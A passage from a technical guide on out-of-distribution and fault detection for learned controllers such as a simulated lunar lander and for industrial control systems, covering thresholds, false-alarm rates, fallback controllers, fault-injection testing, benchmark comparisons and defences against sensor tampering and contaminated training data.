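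The rule explains only part of the difference. The July study used one task and nine faults, while the November average covers six tasks and four faults and leaves out some of the hardest faults, such as delayed observations. But the July results also suggest that the threshold contributed. For exaggerated motion, the dynamics model had the best AUROC, 0.927, but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that used window features and a percentile threshold took 27 steps, though its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.899.

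The dynamics model had the shorter delay in November, but it raised an alarm on 4.9 per cent of clean steps, which would be about 8,800 false alarms an hour on the lander. Some of its quick detections may also have been luck, since a screen that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps would have an average delay of only 19 steps. Real false alarms come in bursts, so luck helps less than this figure suggests. The slowest detector in the November study had the same false-alarm rate and an average delay of 225 steps. Even so, a delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

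The November study also included a per-episode rule, which set DEXTER+C's threshold at the 95th percentile of the highest cumulative sums in clean episodes. DEXTER+C took 132 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER, whose threshold was a percentile of step scores. Despite the stricter rule, DEXTER+C raised alarms on 4.2 per cent of clean steps. A few clean episodes may account for most of those alarms, because a cumulative sum can stay above the threshold long after first crossing it.

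### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several steps in a row exceed the threshold. If scores are independent and 5 per cent of clean steps exceed it, three in a row are rare and five are very rare. Correlation between successive scores removes most of this benefit. The last column of the table assumes that 5 per cent of clean steps still exceed the threshold, but that each step that does so has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

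| Steps required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent scores | False alarms per hour, correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,550 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 21 | 1,150 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 740 |

A run of flagged steps counts as one false alarm here. If scores are independent, requiring five flagged steps in a row is enough to keep the rate below one false alarm in ten hours. Correlated scores require 45, which adds almost a second of delay to every detection.

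The rule also delays the detection of weak faults more than strong ones. If a fault gives each step an independent 95 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, getting five in a row takes about six steps on average. If the chance is 50 per cent, it takes 62. Acting when, say, five of the last ten steps exceed the threshold is less sensitive to a single low score. Either way, the engineer should choose the number using whole clean flights and not by multiplying probabilities.

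### Choosing a fallback

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used design called the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between a high-performance controller for normal use and a simpler one that engineers have verified to be safe. An input screen can serve as the decision module.

| Fallback | Where it works | Main difficulty |
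|---|---|---|
| Safe action, such as stopping | A slow vehicle with room to stop | Some machines have no such action; a lander that cuts its engines falls |
| Simpler controller | A machine that must keep moving | It may depend on the same faulty sensor |
| Human | A slow process with an attentive operator | Taking over can use up dozens of steps |

For the lander, the obvious fallback is a hand-written controller, and the simulator's source file includes one for demonstrations. It reads the same eight numbers as the learned controller, so it could deal with an unfamiliar position but not with a broken height sensor. For sensor faults, the fallback needs a second sensor or an estimate based on the remaining sensors.

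An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. Torfah and colleagues trained a monitor for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. It predicts whether the aircraft will stray from the centreline several steps later, and they recommend choosing that interval according to how long the safe response takes. The monitor learns from labelled simulations, so an engineer with only clean data can't copy it directly, but can still calculate the longest acceptable detection delay by subtracting the fallback's response time from the time available before a crash.

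### The cost of needless switching

Switching makes sense when it prevents more harm than the false alarms cause. In the earlier example, where 0.2 per cent of alarms were real, there were 526 false alarms for every real one, so switching on a real alarm would have to prevent more than 526 times the harm caused by a needless switch.

Suppose the learned controller crashes in 0.5 per cent of clean flights and the fallback in 2 per cent. If the screen hands over control in 5 per cent of clean flights, it adds about 0.075 percentage points to the crash rate. If it instead flags 5 per cent of steps, it hands over control in nearly every flight, and the crash rate rises towards 2 per cent.

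Torfah and colleagues warn that operators tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms, which defeats its purpose. They recommend allowing both missed dangers and false alarms, but giving missed dangers more weight.

An engineer can make alarms less disruptive by using two thresholds. An outlier score above the lower one might only save the recording or slow the machine, while a score above the higher one triggers the fallback. The engineer can then review the mild alarms for early signs of a fault.

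### Returning control

If the machine returns control to the learned controller as soon as the score drops below the threshold, a score that hovers around the threshold will make it switch back and forth. The usual remedy is to return control only after the score has stayed below a second, lower threshold for some time. For example, the screen might switch at a score of 0.60 and return control after 50 consecutive steps below 0.55.

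This works only if clean scores are normally well below the return level. If 5 per cent of clean steps exceed that level at random, it takes an average of 240 steps, or almost five seconds, to get 50 quiet steps in a row.

In Torfah and colleagues' aircraft test, the monitor switched to the safe controller when the aircraft crossed a long stretch of skid marks that hid the centreline, and switched back once the aircraft had passed them. Deciding when to switch back was fairly simple because the monitor's inputs were outside conditions, such as skid marks and the weather, that don't depend on which controller is steering.

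The lander's screen checks positions and speeds, which depend on the controller. The screen was fitted to the learned controller's flights, so its scores may stay high under the fallback, which flies differently, even after the original problem has gone. To decide when to switch back to the learned controller, the engineer can record clean flights under the fallback and fit a separate screen to them. For a ten-second flight, letting the fallback finish the landing is simpler.

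Cai and Koutsoukos suggest resetting the cumulative sum after an alarm. If the fault is still present when the learned controller takes over again, the sum has to build up from zero, and the machine goes through the full detection delay a second time. The system should therefore either check that the fault has gone before returning control, or limit how many times it tries to return it.

### Recalibrating as the machine ages

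Engines weaken, sensors drift and joints loosen, so the scores of clean inputs change over time. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 0.1 per cent of them, or 180 an hour. If wear raises the average score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 1.8 per cent, or about 3,300 an hour.

Recalibration means recording new clean flights and setting the threshold again. It doesn't necessarily require a new detector. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software, for example, can calibrate an already fitted detector using a separate set of normal data. If the controller itself has changed, or if the screen no longer separates faults from clean flights, the engineer has to refit the detector as well.

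The new recordings may contain a slowly developing fault. If software resets the threshold every week from the latest flights, a bearing that wears out over a year may never trigger an alarm, because each week's scores look much like those of the week before. The engineer should keep the original calibration flights for comparison, limit how far the threshold can move without an inspection, and confirm that the machine is sound before treating new recordings as clean.

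## Measuring which faults the screen catches

With a detector, a threshold and a fallback in place, the engineer still doesn't know which faults will raise an alarm in time. The engineer can measure only false alarms from clean flights, so measuring detection requires creating faults on purpose and recording how the screen responds.

### Injecting the faults

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the faults the machine could plausibly suffer, covering each sensor, each engine, the links between them and the surroundings.
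2. Choose several severities for each fault, from barely noticeable to bad enough to cause a crash.
3. Start the fault partway through a normal flight and keep it going until the flight ends.
4. Run the complete screen at the threshold it will have in service, and record the step of the first alarm.
5. Repeat the flight with the same random seed and no fault. This flight is the "clean twin".
6. Enter the results in a table with one row for each fault and severity.

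Suppose the fallback has to take over within 50 steps (one second). The table gives invented results for a height sensor that reads too high, with 60 flights at each severity.

| Error in the height reading | Faulty flights with an alarm within 50 steps | Median delay, in steps | Clean twins with an alarm in the same 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 of 60 | over 50 | 3 of 60 |
| 0.2 | 41 of 60 | 30 | 3 of 60 |
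| 0.5 | 60 of 60 | 2 | 3 of 60 |

At the smallest error, the screen raises an alarm in four faulty flights but also in three clean twins, so it detects almost nothing. Without the last column, those four alarms would look like detections.

The catch rates in such a table are less certain when they come from few flights. A screen that catches a fault in all of 20 flights could still miss it up to 14 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. It takes 59 flights without a miss to bring that limit below 5 per cent. Testing nine faults at three severities, with 60 flights for each combination, takes 1,620 ten-second flights, or four and a half hours of simulated flying.

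The engineer should choose fault severities by their effect on the machine, before looking at any detector's scores. Otherwise, the engineer could easily pick levels that make a favourite detector look good. In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues first measured how much each fault changed the flight at a range of settings, then picked five levels at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect they could produce. For some faults, a higher setting had a smaller effect, so the setting alone would have been a poor guide to severity.

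Both of Mittag and colleagues' studies start every fault a third of the way through the episode. A screen that does well at that point might do worse during touchdown, when clean inputs often get higher scores, so the engineer should also test faults that start at other stages of the flight.

### Replayed and live faults

The engineer can inject sensory faults, such as a noisy height reading, by editing recordings of clean flights. This is quick and gives every detector the same data.

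Testing for dynamics faults requires a live run, because each altered movement changes the next observation and therefore the next action. If the engineer edited a recording to show a stuck engine, the craft in the recording would still move as though the engine had worked.

Replay leaves out the controller's reaction. In a real flight, the controller would act on the noisy height, and the craft would soon fly differently. This hardly matters if the alarm comes within a few steps, but a live run is a better test of sensor faults that take longer to detect. With delayed readings, for example, the controller would correct out-of-date errors, and the resulting wobble might be easier to detect than the delay itself.

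### Comparing the same moment in two flights

Many detectors' scores rise or fall during a normal flight. If a test compares the steps after a fault with the steps before it, this drift can look like detection. In the invented scores below, the fault starts after step 200 and adds only 0.01 to the score.

| Step | Clean twin | Faulty flight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
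| 300 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Within the faulty flight, both later scores are higher than both earlier ones, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. But the clean twin's later scores are also higher than its earlier ones, so the same test would give an AUROC of 1 on a flight with no fault.

A matched-time comparison instead sets the faulty scores at steps 300 and 400 against the clean scores at the same steps. The faulty score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, drift still hides the fault, with a faulty score of 0.49 and a clean score of 0.52. Subtracting each step's average clean score before comparing removes that drift as well.

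One detector uses Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two nearly identical paths separate. It finds the stretch of clean flight most similar to the current one and scores how fast the two diverge. Mittag and colleagues tested it on the lander in *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026). They measured a mean AUROC of 0.90 when they compared steps within a flight, but 0.54, barely better than guessing, when they compared steps at matched times.

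They confirmed the cause by labelling the last two thirds of clean flights as faulty. On these imaginary faults, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.81, the dynamics-model detector 0.68 and kernel density 0.38. Kernel density's scores tend to fall during a normal flight, so a comparison within flights would make it look worse than it is.

Subtracting the result for imaginary faults is only a rough correction. It would reduce the dynamics model's AUROC within flights from 0.935 to 0.76 (0.935 − 0.675 + 0.5), whereas the matched-time AUROC is 0.874.

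### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

Earlier tests of learned controllers did not include this control. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested seven simulated machines, including the lunar lander, with eight faults. Four affected the sensors: noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as stronger or weaker engines.

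Danesh and Fern avoided faults that made the machine fail almost immediately, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm at that point is useless. On the lander, the controller's average reward fell from 213.5 in normal flights to 185.8 with sensor noise and to 81.0 with altered engines.

All the detectors predicted later observations and scored the prediction error. The best was a network with a memory of earlier steps that predicts a range of possible values instead of a single one. On the lander, its AUROC was 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.82 for the other four, with average detection delays of about five and seven steps. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one helped it detect slow sensor drift but usually made it worse at detecting the other sensor faults.

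These delays are less impressive than they look, because the detector also raised alarms on 7 to 8 per cent of clean lander steps. That is at least 12,600 false alarms an hour at 50 steps a second. Alarms raised at random at that rate would take about 12 steps on average to flag a fault. Danesh and Fern say that false-alarm rates need to fall by orders of magnitude.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro altered gravity in two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game *Pong*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues considered the existing tests too few and too simple. They introduced the five standard dynamics faults in the DEXTER tests and the dynamics-model detector that later studies use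 as a baseline. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, the detector outperformed earlier ones on almost all the new tests and tied with Danesh and Fern's network on the older tests.

### Nine faults on the lander

For *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean flights by one trained controller, then tested the detectors on 20 flights for each of nine faults. The table gives the best detector for each fault, with matched-time results. The "window statistics" detector summarises recent observations.

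| Fault | Test | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reading | Replay | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | Replay | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Replay | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Replay | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Late readings | Replay | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% |
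| Exaggerated motion | Live | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% |
| Sticking engine | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradually exaggerated motion | Live | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% |
| Exaggerated motion only when the controller commands the main engine | Live | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% |

The detectors separated four of the five replayed faults from clean flight almost perfectly. These four make readings jump in ways that a real craft's motion could not, or push them well outside their normal region. The fifth fault, late readings, does neither after an initial jump.

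Kernel density was best at detecting a sticking engine, even though it scores one observation at a time and ignores actions. Mittag and colleagues explain that the wrong engine soon pushes the craft into unusual positions and speeds, which kernel density detects. The alarm therefore comes only after the fault has started to disturb the flight. It took 45 steps on average, almost a second.

The low AUROC for the last fault may partly reflect how the test labels its steps. Every step after the start counts as abnormal, but the motion changes only when the controller commands the main engine. Suppose that happens on 27 per cent of steps, and that a detector catches every one of those steps but can only guess on the rest. Its AUROC would be

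0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.635

which is almost exactly the reported figure. The real detector was probably less tidy than this, since exaggerated motion also affects the steps that follow. But a low AUROC here doesn't prove that the fault leaves no evidence. An engineer could look for it by averaging prediction errors separately for each action.

Mittag and colleagues also varied the severity of exaggerated motion, a fault in which the simulator multiplies each change in the lander's state by a fixed factor. The table shows how well the dynamics model detected the fault at each factor.

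| Change in state multiplied by | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.88 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.93 | 17% |

The result in the main table comes from the last row, where every movement is more than twice its normal size. Wear seems more likely to cause an error of about 15 per cent, which is almost undetectable from a single step.

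### Fifteen detectors on six machines

The July tests used one machine and one controller, so their ranking could depend on either. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks: the lander, a two-part pendulum, three walking or running machines, and a version of *Breakout*. They trained ten controllers for each task and repeated the whole experiment with each.

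The first three columns of figures average the results over all six tasks and five severities.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay, in steps | AUROC on the lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 | 0.753 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47 | 0.816 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 39 | 0.913 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 | 0.907 |
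| Dynamics model | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 0.885 |
| ACTI, the researchers' own detector | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 | 0.934 |

The methods rank differently on the lander than they do overall. Kernel density beats Mahalanobis distance on the lander but loses to it by a wide margin overall, probably because several of the other machines have many more state variables. Window statistics also beat the dynamics model on the lander. An engineer should therefore give more weight to results from a similar machine than to an average over all six.

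ACTI had its largest lead on weak faults. At the lowest severity, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the dynamics model and 0.780 for DEXTER. At higher severities, the leading detectors' scores were much closer.

All these delays are for a threshold that flags about 5 per cent of clean steps. The lander needs a threshold that flags fewer clean steps, which would make the delays longer.

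### How ACTI works, and which parts help

ACTI stands for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. It uses two small networks, both fitted to clean flights. The forward network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The backward network works out the current state from the next state and the same action. The program converts each network's error into a likelihood, q, and takes the difference of the logarithms:

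contrast = log q_forward − log q_backward

Some normal movements, such as a touchdown, may be hard to predict in either direction. Mittag and colleagues hoped that the subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty and leave only the unusual part. The program then compares the contrast with its clean average at the same time step:

score = |contrast − clean mean| / clean standard deviation

Finally, it averages the last 20 scores.

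To find out whether the backward network helped, the researchers built a version without it, called ACTI-Forward. It kept the same forward network size, time correction and averaging. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two versions, and ACTI-Forward raised its alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The researchers recommend ACTI-Forward, which is also simpler.

The other parts were more useful. Averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040, and correcting for the time step added 0.009 at the middle severity. Giving the networks the action added 0.010 over all severities. In a pilot study with one controller and no matched times, the action had seemed to add 0.09.

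ACTI's lead over the dynamics model is 0.041, about the same as the gain from averaging, and the dynamics model scored each step without any averaging. Adding the same averaging to the dynamics model might close much of the gap. ACTI would still be much faster, at 1.7 microseconds per step compared with 222, though both easily fit within 20 milliseconds.

### The faults missing from the averages

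The November averages leave out most of the difficult faults. Mittag and colleagues included only the four faults whose severity they could control properly in all six tasks: noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift, and a sticking actuator. The July detectors had found the first three almost perfectly.

They report the other faults separately for each task where they could control the severity. The table gives the AUROCs for the lander, averaged over five severities.

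| Fault | Mahalanobis distance | Window statistics | DEXTER | Dynamics model | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Exaggerated motion | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gradually exaggerated motion | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Late readings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

ACTI's lead over the dynamics model mostly disappears here. The dynamics model's figure for exaggerated motion is also well below the 0.93 it reached in July, at least partly because the average now includes weak faults.

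How hard the action-dependent fault is to detect depends heavily on the system. No detector scored above 0.65 for it on the two-part pendulum, but on *Breakout* ACTI reached 0.89, while the dynamics model reached only 0.60. The fault did not qualify on the lander because the chosen action was either too rare or too common in clean flights.

### The missing tests of isolation forest and local outlier factor

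Neither study used local outlier factor, and isolation forest appears only as part of DEXTER, which applies it to features of ten-step windows rather than to single observations. There seems to be no published fault-injection test of either method on single observations from controllers like these.

The closest evidence for isolation forest comes from Aljaafari and colleagues, who tested a version of DEEDEE that uses only the mean of each ten-step window. This version's AUROC averaged 0.78 for autocorrelated noise in the observations and 0.74 for noise in the state, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for the full detector. However, a ten-step mean is not a single reading. The researchers also compared steps within episodes, so drift may have affected these figures.

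Vardhan and Sztipanovits used a method related to isolation forest to screen single inputs to a braking controller, but they showed only a few example runs.

Mahalanobis distance and kernel density both scored about 0.50 on late readings in November. Isolation forest and local outlier factor are also single-observation detectors, so they are unlikely to do much better.

Local outlier factor may do better than isolation forest when readings drop to zero. Zero is a normal value for most of the lander's eight numbers, so this fault shows up mainly as an unusual combination of values, which isolation forest often misses. Isolation forest with a range check should do well on a sudden shift that pushes readings outside the limits seen in clean data.

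An engineer can test these predictions because *OOD-RL-Bench* is public. Adding a detector requires writing two functions, one that fits the detector to clean flights and one that scores a new flight.

### A coverage table for the lander

The July results are detailed enough for a provisional coverage table. For each fault, the table lists the detector with the shortest average delay and whether that delay is within the one-second limit assumed earlier.

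| Fault | Fastest detector | Average delay, in steps | That detector's AUROC | Within 50 steps on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0 | 0.999 | Yes |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.981 | Yes |
| Noise on every reading | Window statistics | 0.1 | 0.999 | Yes |
| Readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.9 | 0.998 | Yes |
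| Exaggerated motion, 2.2 times normal | Window statistics | 27 | 0.899 | Yes |
| Sticking engine | Mahalanobis distance | 32 | 0.889 | Yes |
| Late readings | Window statistics | 73 | 0.533 | No |
| Gradually exaggerated motion | Window statistics | 81 | 0.799 | No |
| Exaggerated motion with the main engine only | Cumulative sum | 146 | 0.470 | No |

Window statistics and Mahalanobis distance together cover six of the nine faults. The 73-step delay for late readings means little because the detector, with an AUROC of 0.533, scores late readings almost the same as clean ones. Most of the alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began. The same applies to the cumulative sum in the last row.

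Even the six successes are provisional. An average delay of 32 steps can include flights in which the alarm came far too late. A threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to one in ten hours would lengthen the delays. A full coverage table also needs delays for weaker versions of each fault, which the results don't include.

The screen most clearly misses late readings, slow changes in the motion, weak dynamics faults, and faults that appear only with certain actions. A dynamics model helps catch some of these, but it misses drift into a region the craft has never visited if the craft still moves predictably there, because the prediction error stays low. The engineer therefore also needs a detector of unfamiliar observations.

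The table omits faults that the July tests did not include, such as a frozen sensor, wind, stronger gravity, and two faults at once. Danesh and Fern's tests cover wind and gravity, but at a false-alarm rate too high to show whether a usable screen would catch them.

Some of these gaps are easier to close with a direct check than with a better outlier detector. If each observation carries a timestamp, a simple rule can flag late readings. A thrust sensor can reveal an engine that does not respond to commands, and a check for repeated values can catch a frozen height reading within a few steps.

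## Screening against deliberate tampering

Detection rates measured on random faults don't carry over to tampering. A jammed sensor or a weak engine behaves the same way whether or not a screen is running, but a person who alters the inputs can deliberately choose a change that looks normal.

Against tampering, the weakest row of a coverage table matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the size of the error. In the invented height-sensor results from the previous section, the screen raised an alarm in time in 4, 41 and 60 out of 60 flights at the three sizes of error. It catches 58 per cent of accidental faults if each size is equally common, but the figure could be as low as 7 per cent if a person picks the size.

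A change too small for the screen to detect may be harmless. The engineer can check this in simulation by finding the largest sensor error that the screen usually misses, applying it throughout each flight, and counting the crashes. If there are any, the lander needs another safeguard for that sensor.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into those that block communication, those that falsify data or commands, and those that steal information. An input screen mainly helps with falsified data. It can't detect eavesdropping, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

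### Early tests on industrial records

*Log-based Anomaly Detection of CPS Using a Statistical Method* (Harada, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) applied local outlier factor to the log of an automated aquarium, where a robot fed the fish and other units controlled the lights and fans. The researchers divided a million log entries into ten blocks, turned each run of 11 entries into a list of more than 2,000 numbers, and scored it against the rest of its block using k = 20 nearest neighbours. They then reviewed the five highest-scoring runs in each block with the system's developer.

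| Cause of the high score | Runs |
|---|---|
| Conflicting commands to the feeding robot | 2 |
| Unexpected reboot | 4 |
| Failure of a single function, such as a missed feeding | 6 |
| Mixture of faulty and normal events | 11 |
| Rare but harmless combination of events | 21 |
| Changed settings or manual operation | 6 |

Nearly half of the runs pointed to a real fault, and the developer had not known about the conflicting commands. But the detector missed faults that occurred many times. In one stretch of the log, several sensors wrongly reported zero so often that the zeros looked normal and a correct set of readings stood out, an extreme case of masking. All these faults were accidental. Nobody had a complete list of them, so the study gives no detection rate.

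Aboah Boateng and Bruce (2023), in *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System*, tested an outlier detector on deliberate attacks. Their main dataset was SWaT, which comes from a small working water-treatment plant. It has seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. For each feature, COPOD finds the share of clean readings at least as extreme as the new one, then adds up the negative logarithms:

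score = −Σ log(share of clean readings at least as extreme)

Like the histogram detector, this sum can miss dependency anomalies. The researchers fitted one detector to on-off signals and another to continuous ones. The screen raised an alarm when at least 80 per cent of the readings in a 30-second window were flagged by either detector.

On SWaT, Aboah Boateng and Bruce report precision, recall and F1 of 0.93 each, compared with an F1 of 0.88 for an earlier method that used two isolation forests. Their results on WADI, a related water-distribution plant, contain an error, because they report an F1 of 0.92 but their precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.86 give an F1 of 0.84.

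The SWaT figures may overstate the screen's performance too. In a third test, on a traffic-light controller, several F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall. This can't happen if all three describe attacks alone, but it can if the researchers averaged the scores for normal and attack readings. About 88 per cent of SWaT's test readings are normal, so if its scores were averaged this way and weighted by the number of readings, a screen that never raised an alarm would have a recall of about 0.88. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate.

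### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT. The table gives results for five of them when fitted to data without attacks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published F1 scores and shares of missed attacks. Principal component analysis describes each reading by a few main patterns and scores the part those patterns don't capture.

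| Detector | Attack readings missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 14% | 1.5% |
| Neighbour distance | 23% | 0.7% |
| One-class support vector machine | 29% | 0.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 31% | 0.1% |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.1% |

SWaT has one reading a second, so even isolation forest would raise about four false alarms an hour. The test conditions also favoured the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose each threshold, and they shuffled the readings before splitting them, which left near-copies of test readings in the fitting data.

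False-alarm rates were far higher in a test that kept the recordings in time order. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to score the errors of five detectors that predict or reconstruct a plant's readings. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on SWaT's normal training data. On later normal readings, four of the detectors had false-alarm rates of 78 to 80 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent. The fifth, GeCo, which learns explicit models of how the plant's readings change, had a rate of 1.3 per cent.

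Some attacks are hard to detect because they change readings very little. According to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), three of WADI's 15 attacks change readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. The paper argues that this limits the recall of any unsupervised detector. That claim is too strong, because detectors that combine many readings, such as a cumulative sum, can detect small shifts if they last. The paper's method had an F1 of 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI.

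### Isolation forest and adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network get it wrong. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for adversarial images that was fitted without any. An autoencoder rebuilds each image, and the detector measures the error in the rebuilt image and how much the classifier's output differs between the original and rebuilt images. Large alterations tend to raise the error, while small ones tend to raise the difference in output. The researchers fitted an isolation forest to these two measurements from 400 clean images.

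On CIFAR-10, the detector caught an average of 94 per cent of adversarial images and flagged about 10 per cent of clean ones. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, it caught 82 per cent. The published precision figures imply that it also flagged 14 to 23 of the 50 clean images there (28 to 46 per cent). Checking one small CIFAR-10 image took 0.2 seconds, as long as ten passes of the lander's control loop, and the autoencoder step took almost all of that time.

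The attackers in these tests knew everything about the classifier but did not know that the detector existed. *USAD* (2026), which presents a statistical test for batches of images, also includes attackers who take the detector into account. Under those attacks, its detection rate fell to 82 per cent for batches of ten images. An engineer should check that a detector has been tested this way before relying on its published detection rate for adversarial inputs.

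Isolation forest still has an advantage over detectors trained on known attacks. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the two on models that handle both images and text. A supervised network had an AUROC of 0.98 on the kind of attack it was trained on, but only 0.61 and 0.56 on two other sets of attacks. The isolation forest was more consistent across the tests.

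### Tampered records in the clean data

If the "clean" recordings contain tampered or faulty readings, the screen learns to accept them. For example, suppose the lander normally tilts by no more than 0.3 radians, but one altered record shows a tilt of 3. The upper limit of a range check rises to 3, and the check then passes almost any tilt in that direction. Altered records in the calibration set also weaken the screen, because they raise its threshold.

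Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack readings to the normal SWaT data used for fitting, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent of the original number of readings. In a separate test, adding noise to some of the normal readings made little difference. The last column gives each detector's lowest F1 across all these tests.

| Detector | F1, clean fitting data | Lowest F1, contaminated fitting data |
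|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Flagging every reading would give an F1 of 0.22, so local outlier factor and neighbour distance became practically useless. Local outlier factor had already dropped to 0.40 when randomly chosen attack readings made up only 1 per cent of its 50,000 stored readings. That is about 500 readings, far more than the 20 neighbours it uses (k), so they could mask new attack readings. Isolation forest's small subsamples help protect it from this masking.

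The shuffled split probably exaggerates the damage, because the added readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often only seconds apart. Contaminated data might do less to hide a new kind of attack.

The first defence is to control how the clean data are collected. The engineer can inspect the machine before recording, limit who can edit the files, and store a cryptographic checksum to reveal later changes. The calibration flights need the same protection. Ozbek and colleagues kept their calibration data free of added attacks, so they didn't test what happens when both sets contain tampered records.

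Robust fitting is meant to limit the influence of bad records that get through. Aboah Boateng and Bruce removed the most unusual 10 per cent (49,680) of SWaT's training readings before fitting their detector. But those readings came from the plant's normal operation, so this step may have removed rare but legitimate states, the same risk that robust fitting poses for the lander's touchdowns. Robust fitting is also not guaranteed to work, as the drop in robust Mahalanobis distance from 0.73 to 0.60 shows.

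A third defence is to keep an older screen whose fitting data the engineer trusts, and use it to score new recordings before refitting. If the old screen flags many readings that the new one accepts, either normal operation has changed or the new data contain something they shouldn't. The scores can't show which, so someone has to inspect the machine.

Shi and colleagues used three industrial datasets to compare a fixed description of normal errors with one refitted every hour to a 12-hour window of recent data. They paused refitting when alarms were frequent. On WADI, refitting raised the AUROC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, it lowered the AUROC of the GeCo detector from 0.89 to 0.52. SWaT includes an attack that lasts about ten hours, and refitting can absorb such an attack into the description of normal operation.

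They also tried a rule for deciding when to refit. It takes the median squared distance in each hour, then the median of those hourly figures, and divides the result by the average expected if the old description still fits. If the ratio is below 3, the old description is kept, and if it is above 10, a new one is considered. The rule gave a mean AUROC of 0.81 over 15 combinations of detector and dataset, compared with 0.75 for never refitting and 0.76 for always refitting. However, it was applied to each whole recording after the recording had ended, and it worked poorly on a set of short chemical batches, where refitting helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the rule recommended it.

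### Consistency checks and authenticated sensors

A physical consistency check compares readings that ought to agree. On the lander, the change in height over a second should match the vertical speed. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a car's GPS position with its in-vehicle sensors and sets the threshold at the largest disagreement observed between them. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports that such checks respond well to sudden jumps but can take a long time to reveal slow drift.

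Such checks usually depend on experts who know the machine. *GeCos Replacing Experts*, by Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, introduces GeCo, which is designed to learn the checks from records of normal operation instead, in a form that operators can read. In the paper's tests, GeCo performed as well as rules derived by experts.

An authenticated sensor attaches a code to each message so the receiver can confirm that the sensor sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. The code doesn't show that the reading is correct.

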